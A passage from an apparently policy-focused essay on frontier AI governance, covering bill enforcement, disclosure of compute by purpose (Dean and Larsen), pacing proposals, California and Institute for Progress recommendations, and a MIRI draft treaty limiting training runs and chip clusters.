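The blog warns that enforcement depends on a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and that nobody else could step in if that official had no interest in enforcing the law or the rules weren't ready, because the bill overrode state law. That warning was slightly overstated even in July, since according to the summary, state attorneys general who opted in could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Floor preemption would address more of the concern, because a state could also enforce its own stronger law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President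 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the unsettled question of who would decide that a state law was "more protective".

#### Small companies

The biggest problem with a company trigger is that a small company can train a dangerous model. DeepSeek-V3's training run cost under $6 million at $2 per chip-hour, though the company spent much more on research and staff. A start-up building on published methods could spend far less than $1 billion and still train a model that a regulator would want to test.

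Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, that only five to ten American companies make them, and that regulators have too little time and expertise to supervise everyone. This is a good reply for new dangerous capabilities, which large developers will probably reach first, but it is weaker two or three years later, when a start-up can reproduce them for a small fraction of the cost.

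A law could cover any developer that meets either a spending test or a compute test. The FRONTIER Act instead applies its heavier duties only to developers that meet both, so it has the advantages of both tests but also misses any developer that either one would miss.

### Accounting for compute by purpose

A developer can use most of its chips for experiments and AI research agents without adding much to any model's training compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes counting this work too. Each company would account for all its chip time and publish the share it uses to make AI more capable. These figures are meant to verify a slowdown, or "pacing", in which companies move chips from research to other uses, but they would also help a government that only wanted early warning.

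The method has four steps:

1. **Logging.** The company keeps a database of every job on its chips. An entry for a research job records who owns it, the type and number of chip-hours, the code and the datasets. It also names any AI agent that started the job and any agents that the job started, so an auditor can follow a chain of automated research. Entries for customer use show whether the company later trained on the text.
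2. **Labelling.** The company converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers then label each job as capabilities work or something else. Capabilities work includes anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. The company also estimates how many chips were idle.
3. **Auditing.** An outside auditor verifies the results. The company's report includes an estimate of the error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.
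4. **Publishing.** The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with short descriptions of about 30 projects that it labelled as something other than capabilities work. It picks these at random, with larger projects more likely to appear.

Dean and Larsen would first put these disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires. Later they would move them to financial reports, or to a new law, where a false statement would have more serious consequences.

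The random sample is a fairly strong check on large errors. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless computing was really capabilities work, the chance that at least one such project would appear among the 30 is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If the share was 2%, the chance is 45%. A reader would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

#### From 66% to 20%

Dean and Larsen give an example of how a company's disclosures might look before and after a slowdown.

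| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Everything else, such as safeguards, other research and idle chips | 15% | 29% |

The 66% includes 2% for customer conversations that the company later uses in training. If the company has 100,000 H100-equivalents, capabilities research falls from 66,000 chips to 20,000. Of the 46,000 chips freed, 32,000 go to customers and 14,000 to everything else. The company could therefore earn more from customers in the short term while its research slowed.

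But limiting the share of compute used for research does not limit the amount. If the company grew to 330,000 chips, 20% would again be 66,000. At the 4.1-fold yearly growth in Kumar and Manning's forecast for total AI compute, this would take about ten months, and better algorithms would make those chips more productive in the meantime. A government would need to know the company's total compute as well as the shares, and would have to keep lowering the permitted share to hold research at the same level.

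#### The 6% error

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. This figure is their own estimate and doesn't come from an audit at an AI company.

If the audit's 6% margin of error means 6% of all the company's compute, a reported 20% for capabilities research could really be 26%, which would still be a large cut from 66%. But for a company with 100,000 H100s, 6% is 6,000 chips, which could perform about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. An audit this accurate could confirm that a company had slowed down overall, but it could not rule out a secret training run seven times as large as the EU's threshold.

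#### Why the labels need judgement about algorithms

Compute monitoring can count chip-hours, but determining what they were used for requires someone to examine the methods and data. Suppose two jobs each use 1,000 H100s for a week, or about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. One trains a model to write better software, and the other trains it to admit when it is unsure. Both jobs could have identical chips, power use and network traffic, so an auditor would need to read the code and training examples to tell them apart.

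Even then, the label might be unclear. A model that can detect its own uncertainty may also make fewer mistakes on long tasks. That would make it more capable, so the second job would also count as capabilities work under Dean and Larsen's broad rule. They admit that a precise definition is hard to write and that many cases are borderline.

The judgement is still easier here than under a law that banned dangerous research. An auditor reviews work the company has already done, with access to its code and data, and a wrong label changes a percentage instead of stopping a project. The broad rule also makes it harder for a company to pass off capabilities work as safety research, although it makes some real safety research look like a problem.

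*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Dean and Larsen, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, suggests a way to avoid much of this judgement. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, with few exceptions. That would leave at most 5% for secret research. A company that hid capabilities work in the safety share would be giving it to competitors, and outsiders could see any obvious abuse. Auditors would still need access to the company's systems to check the shares, and the government would adjust the minimums based on tests of how fast capabilities were improving.

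The same proposals include three other options:

- a temporary halt, in which all compute goes to serving customers
- a rule that companies may do AI research only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months
- a limit on the risk that a company may create, as judged by outside assessors

Records of compute by purpose would help most with the delay between training a model and using it for research. An entry listing both the model and the kind of work could confirm Anthropic's promised 14-day wait, which ordinary chip records could not. Applying the limit on risk would require far more judgement. Lifland and colleagues give less than 1% existential risk a month as an example. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would create about an 11% risk, and nobody can reliably measure whether the monthly risk is 1% or 0.01%.

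#### The Californian and Institute for Progress proposals

In November 2026, California's expert panel recommended disclosure of compute used to automate AI development. That is narrower than Dean and Larsen's category of capabilities research, which would include a training run that people planned and managed. Such a run might not count as automated development. The state could therefore learn of a rise in automated research, but it would miss a company that moved chips from serving customers to human-directed research.

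CalMatters reports that the panel also wants the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies, which now choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The panel would also allow the government to limit the use of AI to design AI. Legislators would have to pass new laws for any of this to take effect.

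The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would wait for evidence of severe risk before asking companies to redirect their compute. It wants the government to specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to shift chips and staff to customer services, new applications or research that makes automation safer. Capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today.

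This plan would sacrifice less than an immediate slowdown if automated research turned out to be harmless. However, the thresholds do not exist yet, and the measures of AI progress they might depend on are still disputed. Under the institute's recommendations, written by Fist and colleagues, most disclosures about research automation would stay voluntary, so a government might have to rely on these disputed measures to decide whether a company had crossed a threshold.

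#### Legal powers

Lifland and colleagues say the US government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog objects that no existing US statute explicitly mentions compute allocation. The government has restricted particular models through export controls, but limiting how much compute a company may use for research would be a much bigger step, and courts might well expect Congress to authorise it. A law requiring companies to publish how they allocate their compute would be easier to pass and would by itself give a government most of the warning.

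### A treaty on chips and research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would limit both chips and research. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to report it and submit the training code to an international body, which could refuse permission. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

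These limits are far below the compute used in current training runs. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal to train. Covenant-72B, the largest known decentralised run at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, would need permission.

The limit on clusters is meant to keep large runs out of unmonitored buildings. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they could reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 in 18 days and the post-training limit of 10^23 in six months. Someone could therefore break both rules with a cluster small enough to own without registration.

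The treaty limits research because better algorithms would steadily weaken its limits on compute. Limits on research alone would be just as fragile, since anyone with a secret method and a large unregistered data centre could use that method at full scale. Each set of limits keeps the other effective for longer, but the research limits still depend on a definition of dangerous research that nobody has written.

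Many governments would object that the treaty gives up too much to avoid a danger nobody has measured. The Institute for Progress says more advanced AI could bring faster economic growth and new cures for diseases. Scher and colleagues would reply that people could keep using existing models, and that waiting for proof is reckless if the first clear evidence might be a model nobody can control. Anyone who thinks such a loss of control is very unlikely has little reason to accept the treaty. Even someone who takes the risk seriously could doubt that the treaty would work, since a state could gain a lot by cheating and inspectors could not find every small cluster.

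The United States and China would both have to take part, but neither has proposed anything like this. Lifland and colleagues would start with American rules and extend them to other countries later. They argue that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer methods to steal. That depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models, which is uncertain even for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

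As a smaller step, the Institute for Progress recommends using the existing dialogue between the two governments to write guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants CAISI and AI companies to build a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. Such a data centre would be useful for domestic company audits even if no treaty followed.
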